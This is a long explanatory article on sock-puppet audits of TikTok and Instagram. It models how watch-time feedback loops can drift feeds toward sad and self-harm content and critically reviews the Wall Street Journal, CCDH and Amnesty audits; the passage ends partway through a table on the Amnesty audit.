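# What sock-puppet audits of TikTok and Instagram show about feeds that drift toward sad and self-harm content

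## What is a sock-puppet audit, and which two feedback loops can it tell apart?

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers test an online platform from the outside. They open accounts that pose as ordinary users, run them by script or by hand under fixed rules, and record what the platform shows them. Journalists, advocacy groups and academics have used the method on TikTok since the Wall Street Journal ran bots there in 2021, and others have used it on Instagram. Many of these audits measure drift, which is a rise over time in the share of a feed that falls in one category of content. The category here is sad content, meaning videos labeled as being about sadness, depression or hopelessness, though the exact definition varies between audits. Some audits also count videos about self-harm.

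A feed may drift toward sad and self-harm content because the viewer grows sadder and watches more of it. A script has no mood to change, so if its feed also drifts, the cause must be what the platform's software infers about the account.

### How a feed picks the next video

TikTok opens on the For You feed, which plays one full-screen video at a time, and users swipe to reach the next. According to TikTok's *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system*, the system first retrieves a large number of candidate videos that have passed moderation. Machine-learning models then predict whether the user would like, share, skip or finish each video, or watch it for a certain length of time. The system combines these predictions into one score per video and sorts the candidates by score. A similarity check then replaces top-ranked videos that are too alike, for example because they use the same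 sound. Other short-video services work similarly. *Heterogeneous Multi-treatment Uplift Modeling for Trade-off Optimization in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) describes a pipeline that narrows the pool in stages and does the last reordering in the app on the user's device.

Videos in a feed of this kind start without a click, so clicks provide little information for the predictions. *Beyond a Scalar* (2026) explains that watch time has become the main feedback instead, because platforms log it for nearly every video they show. Likes and comments are much scarcer. Long videos collect more watch time whether or not anyone cares for them, so *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) proposes comparing each viewing with how long other people watched the same video and how long this user watches other videos. A correction like that gives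 weight to lingering, which means watching one video longer than others or watching it again. TikTok (2023), in *How TikTok recommends videos #ForYou*, gives finishing a longer video as an example of a strong indicator of interest.

The platform uses such signals to build a user estimate, a stored and constantly updated guess about what an account will watch. In many systems, part of this estimate is a row of numbers attached to the user's ID. The estimate also draws on other people's behaviour. If two accounts have watched the same two videos and one has also watched a third, the system may predict that the other will watch it too. The system can therefore recommend more despairing videos to someone who lingers on one without having a category called "sad", as long as people who linger on one such video tend to linger on others.

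A new account has no history, so TikTok invites the user to pick some interests and shows a general selection of popular videos to anyone who declines. After that, its estimate of the user's interests depends on behaviour and can change fast. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe a ByteDance system that turns user actions into training data as they arrive and sends the updated parameters to the live recommender every few minutes. They name BytePlus Recommend as the product that uses it, so the paper shows what ByteDance can build but only suggests that TikTok may work the same way.

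The estimate can also update faster than the feed visibly changes. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, found that TikTok's website loads videos in batches of 5 to 11. They also analysed viewing histories that TikTok users had donated, and the 10, 50 or 100 videos after a like resembled the liked video slightly less, on average, than the ones before it. That finding concerns likes and shares, and lingering may work differently. But it gives some reason to expect that the estimate changes the feed gradually over many viewings, with no single viewing visibly changing the next video.

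Lingering on a video counts as interest even when the viewer dislikes it. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) write in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, a Google paper about YouTube Shorts, that "recommender systems cannot observe user preference directly". They imagine three people who watch a long video to its end. One then scrolls on, one presses like and one presses dislike, but all three have the same watch time. Someone who stops at a video out of alarm, or to work out whether a stranger is all right, can likewise record the same watch time as someone who enjoys it.

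Platforms can do something about this. Chang and colleagues built a model that first sets aside the watching predicted by a video's length, the user's habits and the session, then splits the rest into consumption, active response, and whether that response is positive or negative. In live tests on Shorts, it raised a measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. But the model has to learn whether a response is positive or negative from likes, dislikes and surveys, which are sparse. These also capture whether viewers approve of a video rather than whether they are better off for having seen it, and a miserable teenager may well like a sad video.

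Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, interviewed 27 people aged 14 to 19 in the UK. They report that attention that came from curiosity, concern or disagreement "was still registered as interest". This agrees with the engineers' account, although the interviewees could describe only how their feeds seemed to them and could not see the software.

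### What auditors do

The word "audit" comes from research on discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial bias in housing, and later researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under different names. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) applied the idea to internet platforms in *Auditing Algorithms*. In their sock-puppet audit, computer programs impersonate users, and the researchers vary one thing about the impersonation while keeping the rest constant. This control is the method's advantage over histories donated by real users, which are more natural but make it hard to tell what caused what.

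An audit usually starts with a clean device and a new account, so that the platform has little information except the account's behaviour. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied TikTok's app on emulated Android phones. They reset each phone's advertising ID, wiped the app's stored data, registered with random email addresses, skipped the question about interests and refused access to the phone's contacts. The account also needs a date of birth. TikTok restricts some material for users aged 13 to 17, so an audit about teenagers has to use accounts registered with a teenager's date of birth.

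An audit also needs a rule for what to watch. Kaplan and colleagues studied cooking, fitness and sports betting. Their scripts first searched for the chosen topic and watched the first 25 results. After that, they watched every video on the topic in full and left every other video after 0.2 to 2 seconds. Because a search is an explicit sign of interest, an audit that begins with one cannot show what lingering alone would have done.

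The researchers record what appears as the account scrolls, and the recording itself can contaminate the test. The easy way to get a video's web address is to tap "Share", but the system might count that as a sign of interest, so Kaplan and colleagues read the addresses from the app's network traffic instead.

A person or a classifier then has to decide which videos belong to the category. In a scripted audit, this labelling often happens twice, first during the run, to determine whether the script lingers on a video, and again afterwards, when the researchers count. A loose label therefore inflates the count and also changes what the account watches, which in turn changes the feed.

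An audit also needs a baseline account for comparison, one that does not linger on the content under study. Without it, a rise in sad videos might only reflect a week of bad news. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran each test account at the same time as a control account. They also ran a pair of accounts that behaved identically. Even identical accounts receive different feeds, so a difference between test and control means little until one knows how large that noise is. Kaplan and colleagues cloned accounts by replaying one account's recorded viewing to TikTok from several new accounts, then let the copies behave differently.

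A further check, which many audits omit, is whether the platform recorded what the bots did. Mosnar and colleagues used European data-protection law to request TikTok's records on their bots. The watch histories matched the bots' activity almost exactly, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. The bots had used TikTok's website, and an audit there whose bots showed interest by liking videos might have tested nothing.

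Some sock-puppet accounts are scripted, which means researchers set the rules for every action in advance. A scripted account may linger on one video and skip the next, but nothing it is shown changes those rules. Other accounts are run by a person who holds the phone and follows written instructions. AI Forensics' *TikTok’s Role in Youth Mental Health* (2023), a project with Amnesty International about feeds for supposed 13-year-olds, used both kinds. Sandvig and colleagues list the drawbacks of human testers in older audit studies. Two people differ in more ways than the one under study, and testers who expect a result may subtly help to produce it. On a video feed, even half a second of hesitation could influence the result. Hours of despairing videos could also affect a tester's mood, and therefore how they respond to later videos.

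An automated account can still change its behaviour during an audit. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) built a program that learns by trial and error which actions push TikTok's feed toward a chosen topic and tone. It has no mood, but its behaviour changes with what the feed shows it. Such a program is better for finding out how far a feed can be pushed than for finding out what happens to a user whose behaviour stays the same.

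### The estimate loop and the mood loop

Suppose a fictional fourteen-year-old, Jodie, and a script open new accounts on the same evening with the same declared age. On the first day, both watch every sad video to the end and swipe past everything else within two seconds. The script is programmed to do this, while Jodie does it because she has had a bad week. If both are shown the same videos, the platform receives the same record from each.

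In the first loop, the estimate loop, the feed limits what an account can linger on, since neither Jodie nor the script can watch a video that never appears. Lingering updates the user estimate, which shapes the next feed. If that feed has more sad videos, the same rule produces more lingering, and the cycle repeats with more of both. Working out how far this can go under a fixed rule requires a numerical model.

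In the mood loop, the feed changes a person's mental state, which changes what they linger on, which in turn changes the feed. Suppose Jodie feels lower after the first evening. On the second day she stops at videos she would have swiped past before, and replays one of them. She has changed her rule for what to linger on without noticing. She might instead feel comforted, or get bored and look for football. In each case her lingering affects the feed through the user estimate, so the mood loop shares some of the same arrows as the estimate loop.

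| Arrow | Jodie | The script |
|---|---|---|
| Feed → what the account can linger on | present | present |
| Lingering → user estimate | present | present |
| User estimate → next feed | present | present |
| Feed → mental state | possible | missing |
| Mental state → lingering | possible | nothing to start from |

A sock-puppet audit leaves out the feed's effect on a user's mental state. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) gives a useful notation for this. At step $t$, the system serves videos $a_t$ and the user responds with feedback $c_t$. The system's internal model $\theta$ then updates, so that $\theta_{t+1}$ depends on $\theta_t$, $a_t$ and $c_t$. The user's interests $\mu$ may also update, with $\mu_{t+1}$ depending on $\mu_t$, $a_t$ and $c_t$. Mood is not the same as interest, but it can affect $\mu$ by changing what a person is inclined to watch. The script's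 interests are fixed by construction, so $\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t$ at every step, while $\theta$ keeps changing. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) also distinguishes models of recommendation in which viewers' preferences change from those in which they stay fixed. The fixed-preference models still have a feedback loop, because the system keeps updating its estimate of those preferences.

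The table lists "possible" for Jodie because there is some evidence for those two arrows, though the best of it comes from outside video feeds. Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, ran four studies with 1,145 people in all. People in a worse mood later read more negative web pages, and people who read more negative pages felt worse afterwards. Experiments that manipulated mood and page content in turn supported cause in both directions. The associations were small (correlations of roughly 0.10 and 0.13 in a sample of 400), and participants chose their own pages rather than having a feed choose for them. In an example that does involve a feed, a 19-year-old told Winstone and colleagues about opening Instagram while low and happening to hesitate on videos that matched how she felt, "and then it just spirals". Her account fits a mood loop,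 but an estimate loop would feel roughly the same to someone who was already low and stayed that way.

If Jodie's feed fills with sad videos, either loop or both could be responsible, and her watch history can't show which. If the script's feed also fills with sad videos while a baseline account's does not, then the estimate loop is enough to produce drift, because the script cannot change. This result does not yet show whether the mood loop also operates.

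## How can a feed drift toward sadness when the viewer has no mood?

A small numerical model can show how far the estimate loop shifts a feed when the viewer's habits never change. The model is an illustration and does not reproduce any platform's algorithm. It uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, and they are not estimated from data.

### A feed that copies what the account lingers on

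Suppose a platform sends out videos in batches of 100, and the first batch reflects the platform's general mix, with 5 sad videos and 95 others. A scripted account lingers on 60% of the sad videos and 20% of the others, or 3 sad videos and 19 others. Sad videos make up 5% of the batch but 14% of the videos the account lingers on (3 out of 22).

The platform then fills 70 places in the next batch with the mix that the account lingered on and the other 30 with the general mix. This second batch has about 11 sad videos, twice as many as the first. The script applies the same rule to it, and the third batch has about 20.

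In symbols, let $s$ be the share of sad videos in a batch, and let $r$ be how many times likelier the account is to linger on a sad video than on another. The sad share of the videos it lingers on is

$$w = \frac{rs}{1 + (r-1)s}$$

and the sad share of the next batch is

$$s' = (1-e)w + eb$$

where $e$ is the part of the feed that the platform does not personalise and $b$ is the sad share in that part. The example has $b$ = 5%, $e$ = 0.3 and $r$ = 3. The sad share goes from 5% to 11, 20, 32, 42, 50 and 54%, and settles near 58%. At the end the script is still exactly three times as likely to linger on a sad video as on any other. It lingers on more of them because the feed contains more of them.

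With $r = 1$, the account lingers on sad videos no more than on others, and their share of the feed stays at 5%. With $r = 1/3$, the account tends to skip sad videos, and their share falls to about 2%. It can't fall below 1.5% because the general part of the feed keeps supplying a few.

A small preference for sad videos raises their share of the feed much less than a large one. While sad videos are rare, $w$ is close to $rs$, so each batch multiplies the share by roughly $(1-e)r$, and the general mix then adds 1.5 points. The multiplier is 2.1 in the example. Growth speeds up from batch to batch only if the multiplier is above 1, which at $e$ = 0.3 means an $r$ above about 1.43. At $r$ = 1.2 the share stops near 9%. An audit whose script barely favours sad videos could therefore find almost no drift on a platform where a stronger preference would produce a lot.

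Among other simplifications, the model uses only the latest batch, while a real system draws on a longer history. Averaging over past batches would slow the drift but not change where it settles. The model also assumes that the personalised places exactly copy the mix the account lingered on. A real platform might return a larger or smaller share than the account watched, and auditors have measured this on TikTok.

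### Why the share stops short of 100%

The formula for $w$ is easier to understand as odds. If a batch has 5 sad videos and 95 others, the odds of a video being sad are 1 to 19. Among the videos that an account with $r$ = 3 lingers on, the odds are 3 to 19. If the platform personalised everything ($e$ = 0), the next batch would have those odds, and they would triple with every batch after that. The fifth batch would be 81% sad, and the share would keep climbing toward 100%. The unpersonalised part stops the drift. With $e$ = 0.3, even an account that lingered only on sad videos would get 70 of them in the personalised places and 1.5 in the rest, a ceiling of 71.5%.

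A larger $r$ brings the share closer to this ceiling, but with quickly diminishing returns. The share settles near 45% for $r = 2$, 58% for $r = 3$, 65% for $r = 5$ and 68% for $r = 10$. Once most of what the account lingers on is already sad, a stronger preference adds little.

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that a self-reinforcing loop is guaranteed to run away only if the system is linear. Saturation, which is common in feedback systems, can stabilise it. TikTok feeds seem to level off. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) saw a plateau near 45% for accounts that lingered on mental-health videos. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) estimated long-run shares of about 53% for bots interested in food and 68%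 for bots interested in gaming.

An auditor can't infer the strength of the preference from such a plateau without knowing how much of the feed the platform personalises. In the toy model, a plateau of 45% fits equally well with $r$ = 2 and $e$ = 0.3 or with $r$ = 3 and $e$ just under 0.4.

### Adding the mood loop

The feed can also change the viewer's preference. Jodie starts with roughly the script's preference, but the more sad videos she sees, the more inclined she is to linger on them. A simple way to write this is $r = 3 + 4s$. Her friend starts with no preference but reacts to the feed the same way, so for the friend $r = 1 + 4s$.

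| Viewer | $r$ | Sad share after six updates | Settles near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that favours sad videos | 3 | 54% | 58% |
| Jodie | 3 + 4s | 64% | 66% |
| Neutral script | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Jodie's friend | 1 + 4s | 9% | 60% |
| Script that tends to skip sad videos | 1/3 | 2% | 2% |

By the end, Jodie is 5.6 times as likely to linger on a sad video as on another, up from about 3 times at the start, yet her feed's share of sad videos is only about 8 points higher than the script's. The estimate loop had already brought the feed near its ceiling, so her stronger preference added little. A gap of 8 points might also be hard to distinguish from the ordinary noise between two feeds. A real teenager's mood could therefore have changed even if their feed levels off at a share similar to a script's.

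The gap is slightly wider during the rise, at about 12 points after five updates. However, Jodie's preference responds within a single batch in the model, while real moods may take days to shift. If hers did, her feed would stay close to the script's at first and gradually rise above it later.

In the friend's case, by contrast, a neutral script with $r$ fixed at 1 would keep the feed at 5%, so an audit that used one would report no drift. The friend's own feed also starts at 5% but reaches 60%, and the mood loop causes nearly all of that rise. The share climbs slowly at first, reaching 13% after ten updates, because $r$ is below the take-off value of 1.43 until the share reaches about 11%. After twenty updates it is 51%.

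This second result is much more fragile than the first. If exposure affects the friend half as strongly, so that $r = 1 + 2s$, the share stops at about 7%. The original formula also gives the friend a slight leaning at the start, because $r$ is 1.2 when 5% of the feed is sad. If only exposure above the ordinary 5% matters, so that $r = 1 + 4(s - 0.05)$, the friend starts neutral and the feed stays at 5%. But if something else, such as a week of bad news, pushes the share past about 13%, the share then rises to about 59% on its own. The model therefore shows that a mood loop could cause drift even when a neutral script's feed shows none. Whether it does so in practice depends on how strongly sad videos change what people linger on, which can't be determined from the model.

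### The estimate loop in published theory

Pagan and colleagues draw the same distinction more generally in their classification of the feedback loops that arise when a system makes decisions from machine-learned predictions. In an "individual feedback loop", which corresponds closely to the mood loop, a decision changes the person. In a "feature feedback loop", which corresponds closely to the estimate loop, a decision changes only what the system observes about the person. Their example is the time someone spends looking at content, which depends on what the recommender showed earlier. They stress that both loops can operate at once.

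They also ran each loop separately in a simulated recommender with 1,000 users and one item. With the individual loop, users who began with a high interest in the item became more interested, and those who began with a low interest lost it. The feature loop had a milder effect. The system began by underestimating one group's interest, and after 50,000 steps the loop had corrected the error.

That seems to contradict the toy model, where the estimate loop takes a feed from 5% to 58%, but the two systems measure different things. The simulated recommender tracked the fraction of recommended items that a user clicked, which accounts for how often it had offered them. The toy platform uses only the mix of videos that the account lingered on. As it shows more sad videos, the account lingers on more of them, and the platform counts this as more evidence of interest. An estimate loop therefore doesn't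 always produce runaway drift, but it does when the platform fails to account for its own influence on what people watch.

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) try to correct that failure in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2017) was an earlier attempt to recover the ratings people would have given without a recommender's influence. Krauth and colleagues instead change how the system learns as it runs. In their model, a person's true preferences stay fixed and feedback passes only through the preferences the system infers from ratings, so the model has an estimate loop but no mood loop.

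Suppose one film-watcher likes drama and horror, and another likes drama and science fiction. If the system happens to recommend drama to both at the start, both rate it highly. The system then recommends more drama and never collects the ratings that would show how their tastes differ.

Their remedy, "causal adjustment for feedback loops" (CAFL), mainly works by weighting each observation by the inverse of the probability that the system would have made that recommendation, given what it had inferred so far. A rating therefore counts for more when the system was less likely to show the item. The weighted data then resemble what the system would have collected by recommending at random. A further adjustment covers services that never recommend the same item twice, where some of these probabilities are zero.

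The same idea would stop the drift in the toy model. The platform would reweight the account's behaviour as if every batch had contained the general mix. It would then estimate each time that sad videos make up 14% of what the account lingers on, and the feed would go from 5% to 11% and stay there. This assumes that the platform still aims to recommend videos in proportion to the account's preferences. Better inference doesn't settle what a platform should recommend, and a platform that correctly inferred a preference for sad videos could still fill the feed with them.

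In simulations, CAFL predicted ratings better than the same recommender without it. On a benchmark adapted from earlier work, it reduced mean squared error from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best previous correction. Krauth and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much feedback matters. They compare a recommender that learns from its own recommendations with a "shadow" version that learns from random ones. In one simulated environment, feedback made different users' recommendations more alike. In another, the shadow version's recommendations were more alike, so a lack of variety doesn't prove that feedback caused it. A platform could run this comparison on its own data, but an outside auditor can't make TikTok learn from random recommendations. Auditors have to rely on baseline accounts instead, which are a weaker substitute because TikTok personalises their feeds too.

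The method can in principle handle changing preferences by replacing its fixed preference model with one that depends on time. But someone would still have to specify how moods change, and removing the platform's influence from the estimates would not remove the videos' effect on the viewer.

### The theory of viewers who change

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, by a team at DeepMind, starts from that effect. It uses two familiar terms more narrowly than usual. An "echo chamber" is a change in the user, whose positive or negative interest in an item or a category grows stronger with repeated exposure. A "filter bubble" is only the system's selection of limited content to show.

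To study the echo chamber alone, the team imagines a system that shows the same item over and over, so the recommender makes no choices. It calls the user's interest "degenerate" if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. The main result is that interest degenerates under mild conditions. If there is a level above which interest always has some chance of rising further and below which it always has some chance of falling further, then with probability 1 it will stray beyond any limit at some point, though it may come back. If the steps are also bounded in size, and interest that is already extreme becomes more extreme by at least some minimum amount on average, then it goes off to one extreme and never returns.

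The recommender affects how fast this happens. The team simulated five recommenders that each chose 5 items out of 100 at every step for 5,000 steps. All but the random one soon narrowed both the feed and the user's strongest interests to the same few items, and those with perfect knowledge of the user did so fastest. Random recommendations also drove interests to extremes, but much more slowly. A pure mood loop differs here from the toy model's estimate loop, where random recommendations would hold the feed at 5%. The best remedies in the simulations were to keep exploring at random and to add new items at a steady rate.

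These theorems depend on an assumption about how people's interest responds to repeated exposure. In the simplest version of the team's model, interest can also correct itself, returning to a stable level however often the item appears, as it would for a viewer who tires of sad videos. We cannot tell from the mathematics which kind of viewer is typical. A main limitation, according to the team, is that nobody observes a user's interest directly.

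Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, combine both loops in a model that is a close relative of the toy one. A single user has an opinion $o$ between −1 and +1 and receives articles with a position $p$ of either −1 or +1. Each article moves the opinion:

$$o_{t+1} = \alpha o_0 + \beta o_t + \gamma p_t$$

The three weights add up to 1 and set how much the user's original opinion, current opinion and the new article each influence the user's next opinion. The user is more likely to click on articles that agree with the current opinion. The recommender shows the position with the higher click rate so far, but for a small share $\epsilon$ of the time it shows the other one.

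In the long run the favoured position takes up a share $1-\epsilon$ of the feed, or 95% if $\epsilon$ is 0.05, however strong the user's opinion becomes. With $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both at 0.15, a user who starts at 0.3 and receives mostly positive articles ends up at about 0.6. Setting $\gamma$ to zero turns this user into a script whose opinion stays at 0.3. The feed still ends up 95% positive, so one loop can hide the other outside the toy model too. However, the user whose opinion moved clicks on 77% of recommendations, and the script clicks on about 64%. A platform could see that difference because it records clicks, but someone who looked only at the two feeds could not.

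Rossi and colleagues also find that the recommender gets more clicks when opinions are more extreme, and that raising $\epsilon$ reduces both the distortion and the clicks. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, report a similar pattern for an algorithm that treats tastes as fixed even though its recommendations change them. The algorithm can polarise users' preferences more when it experiments less and relies more on what it has already learned. Under some conditions it still learns those preferences correctly, so a platform can predict users' tastes accurately while changing them.

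Viewers without a strong leaning may change the most. In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, Davidson and Ye (2025) simulated many users on a feed inspired by TikTok's For You page. The recommender responds to watch time, and watching also shifts users' opinions. Populations that began neutral became more polarised, while those that began polarised did not. This resembles the contrast between Jodie's friend and Jodie, though the simulation concerns opinions, not moods, and its equations for how people change are assumptions too.

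Whether a model treats preferences as fixed or changing also affects which recommendations count as safe. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024), a paper with several authors from Meta, considers a platform that never recommends harmful material, although users can find it elsewhere. If preferences are fixed, recommending whatever people are most likely to click on also minimises harm, because each time they click on a recommendation, they don't go looking elsewhere. If people's interests shift toward what they consume, the same policy is no longer guaranteed to minimise harm and can steer them toward the harmful material.

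## What did the first TikTok audits find, from 2021 to 2023?

Three audits between 2021 and 2023 tested how far a real TikTok feed drifts when an account lingers on sad videos or related material. Their best-known results, which measure different things, are that 93% of one feed was about sadness or depression, that videos about body image or mental health appeared every 39 seconds, and that almost one video in two was about mental health.

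### The Wall Street Journal's bots

In July 2021 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation based on more than 100 automated accounts. According to *What Makes TikTok Tick*, each bot had a fake date of birth, an IP address and interests such as yoga, forestry or extreme sports. The Journal never told TikTok about these interests. 5Rights Foundation's *TikTok's Secretive Algorithm Unpacked by The Wall Street Journal* explains that the bots showed them only by pausing on videos or rewatching them. 9to5Mac, a technology news site, reports that each bot checked every video for hashtags or images related to its interests, stopped scrolling when it found a match, and rewatched some of the matches.

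One bot, kentucky_96, had sadness and depression as its interests. Like the others, it started with very popular videos that moderators had vetted. Its 15th video, less than three minutes in, was a 35-second clip about losing people from your life, and the bot watched it twice. Another sad video, about a breakup, came 23 videos and roughly four minutes later. The bot then kept watching the 57th video, about heartbreak, and the 60th, about emotional pain.

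Someone who stops at these videos may be depressed, or may just be getting over a relationship. After about 80 videos and 15 minutes, more of the feed was about relationships, which suggests that TikTok's estimate of the user had shifted toward a breakup. Kentucky_96 swiped past videos about missing an ex, moving on and holding a lover's interest, but stopped at one about mental health and later at others about depression and anxiety. After 224 videos, or about 36 minutes, videos about depression and mental health struggles outnumbered those about relationships. From then on, 93% of its feed was about sadness or depression. Skipping the relationship videos probably shaped the feed as much as lingering on the others did, because the early videos fit an interest in either relationships or depression, and the skips helped distinguish the two.

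In the toy model, even an account that lingered only on sad videos would reach a 93% share only if the platform personalised at least about 93% of the feed. In the later academic audits, the share levelled off much lower, at about 45–68%. TikTok may have personalised feeds more heavily in 2021, the Journal may have used a broader label, or kentucky_96 may have been an extreme case.

The Journal concluded that TikTok can work out what someone is interested in just from how long they linger. Its bots' results support this, because the bots gave no other sign of interest. *What Makes TikTok Tick* also reports the stronger conclusion that watch time, repeat viewings and pauses carry the most weight in TikTok's system. Bots that only pause and rewatch can't establish this, because that would require comparing those signals with likes, shares and follows.

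TikTok replied that the bots' behaviour wasn't representative of real users. This objection has some merit, since a person who feels low may still watch videos about football or cooking, whereas kentucky_96 had only one interest. According to 9to5Mac, the Journal answered that the feeds of bots with diverse interests also narrowed very quickly. But a feed can narrow to several interests without being dominated by the saddest one. Amnesty International later tested accounts that combined an interest in mental health with many others, and their feeds hardly drifted toward mental health.

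The main weakness is that the 93% comes from one bot out of more than 100, with no matching figure from a bot that skipped sad videos. Chance alone probably doesn't explain kentucky_96's feed, because it changed direction twice to match what the bot had watched and skipped. But one bot's feed isn't enough to tell what a typical account following the same rule would have received.

In September 2021 the Journal reported on dozens of automated accounts registered to younger users, aged 13 to 15. According to International Business Times' *How TikTok's Algorithm Traps Minors Into Sex, Drugs Video Loops*, the more these accounts lingered on sexually explicit videos, the more of those videos they received. In December the Journal published another test, with accounts registered as 13-year-olds. Two US senators, Baldwin and Klobuchar (2022), cited it in a letter to TikTok's chief executive, writing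 that the accounts had received tens of thousands of weight-loss videos within a few weeks and, over time, more unmoderated content, often related to self-harm and suicide. To compare that total with kentucky_96's 93%, we would need to know how many videos the accounts received altogether.

TikTok challenged the Journal's methods, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Inside TikTok's Dangerously Addictive Algorithm*, but said it had changed how people can control their recommendations. In December 2021 it also announced plans to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes such as sadness.

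### Eight accounts in four countries

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Deadly by Design* (2022) describes a much smaller test. The Center, an advocacy group that campaigns against online hate and misinformation, opened two accounts each in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, all with a stated age of 13. Each account had a new email address and a fresh install of the app. The researchers used a VPN, which disguises an internet connection's location, and overrode the phone's GPS so that each account appeared to be in its assigned country.

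The researchers ran each account by hand for 30 minutes. They watched videos about body image, mental health, eating disorders or self-harm for ten seconds and liked them, and immediately scrolled past all others. Because they liked every video they lingered on, they did not test the effect of lingering alone.

In each country, one account had a female username from a random name generator and the other had a username that referred to losing weight. The Center called these "standard" and "vulnerable" accounts, citing earlier Instagram research that found users who promote eating disorders often choose related usernames. The table gives the number of videos each group of four accounts received in a combined two hours.

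| Category | Ordinary usernames | Weight-loss usernames |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98 | 249 |
| Body image | 87 | 17 |
| Eating disorders | 29 | 35 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 6 | 74 |

The best-known figures come from these counts and from when certain videos first appeared. The accounts with ordinary usernames received 185 videos about mental health or body image in two hours, or one every 39 seconds. The Center classed videos about eating disorders, self-harm and suicide as "harmful". The accounts with weight-loss usernames received 109 of these videos, about three times as many as the 35 shown to the other accounts. For self-harm and suicide alone, they received 74, about twelve times as many as the 6 shown to the others.

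The categories were broad. "Body image" included beauty products and every video about weight loss, even those with healthy advice. "Mental health" included videos of people talking about their anxieties and insecurities, which made up most of the mental-health videos in the ordinary accounts' feeds. Even the "harmful" group included educational and recovery videos. The Center said this was because researchers often can't determine what a video is meant to do, and because a well-meant one can still distress people.

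The 39-second interval also depends on how fast the testers scrolled. If they took three seconds to get past each irrelevant video, they would have seen about 1,900 videos in two hours, and the 185 relevant ones would be roughly a tenth of the total. In a feed with the same mix, a teenager who watched every video for 20 seconds would see a relevant one about every three and a half minutes.

The times of first appearance are even weaker evidence of drift. One ordinary account received a video about suicide after 2.6 minutes and one received a video about eating disorders after 8 minutes, but these are the fastest times among four accounts. A video that appears so early may be part of the general mix that TikTok shows new users, like kentucky_96's first sad video. Showing a suicide video to a 13-year-old's account in its first three minutes is still serious, but it could be a failure of moderation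 that has little to do with a feedback loop.

Mental-health videos rose from 6% of the weight-loss accounts' feeds in the first ten minutes to 27% in the last ten. This is better evidence of drift than the 39-second figure, because a share of the feed doesn't have the same problem. However, the audit had no baseline account. All eight accounts watched and liked the content under study, so the ones with ordinary usernames can't show what TikTok recommends to someone who ignores it.

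The comparison has only four accounts in each group, and the published totals pool them, so the 74 self-harm and suicide videos may have come fairly evenly from all four accounts or mostly from one. The videos are also not independent observations, because liking one makes the next more likely. In the toy model, while a category is rare, its share slightly more than doubles with each batch. An account that by chance is shown its first self-harm video three batches before another account could therefore have about nine times as many in its feed at the same moment, even if both follow the same rule.

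If the username made no difference, the two accounts in each country would be equally likely to receive more self-harm videos, and the weight-loss account would receive more in all four countries one time in 16. Even that result, the clearest this design could produce, would therefore be weak evidence by the usual standards of statistics.

The username explanation also fits the other counts poorly. If TikTok had inferred from the username that the user wanted to lose weight, it should have shown more body-image videos, since that category includes weight loss. The accounts with weight-loss usernames received only a fifth as many of these as the other accounts, and just six more videos about eating disorders. Nearly all of their excess was in mental health and self-harm. Perhaps some accounts happened to meet mental-health videos early while others met body-image videos, and the estimate loop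 then made their feeds diverge. Or people with such usernames may tend to watch self-harm videos, and TikTok's system may have learned this. Eight accounts are too few to tell. A better test would use many accounts per username and measure how much the feeds of identical accounts differ.

Yu (2022), in *TikTok pushes harmful content to teens every 39 seconds, new report claims*, quotes TikTok's reply that the test "does not reflect genuine behavior or viewing experiences of real people". The company also objected that the sample was small. The sample size is a strong objection to the threefold and twelvefold differences, but a weaker one to the finding that an account registered to a 13-year-old can receive videos about suicide and self-harm within half an hour, because one example is enough to show that.

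### Amnesty International's ten-day audit

Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) describes a longer audit that included baseline accounts. Amnesty ran it in June and July 2023 with AI Forensics and the Algorithmic Transparency Institute, part of the US National Conference on Citizenship. They set up 40 automated accounts, half for the United States and half for Kenya. TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts before the audit ended, possibly because they used a VPN to appear to be in Kenya. The results come from the remaining 31.

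All the accounts posed as 13-year-olds and ran for just under an hour a day for ten days. They never liked, commented, searched or followed, which limited how much the audit promoted harmful videos to other people. They signalled interest only by watching a video twice if its description contained a term from a prepared list. Each of the four types of account had its own list.

| Type of account | What it watched twice | Share of feed with a mental-health term |
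|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Videos with any of 150 mental-health terms | 40–55% at the first peak (US) |
| Narrowing | The same, then only videos with one of 64 terms often linked to overtly depressive or self-harm content | 40–55% at the first peak, then falling (US) |
| Mixed | Videos with any of 480 general-interest terms or the 150 mental-health terms | Under 1% (US), 0.4–1.4% (Kenya) |
| General interest (baseline) | Videos with any of the 480 general-interest terms | 2–4% in three of five US accounts, 0.6–0.7% in Kenya |

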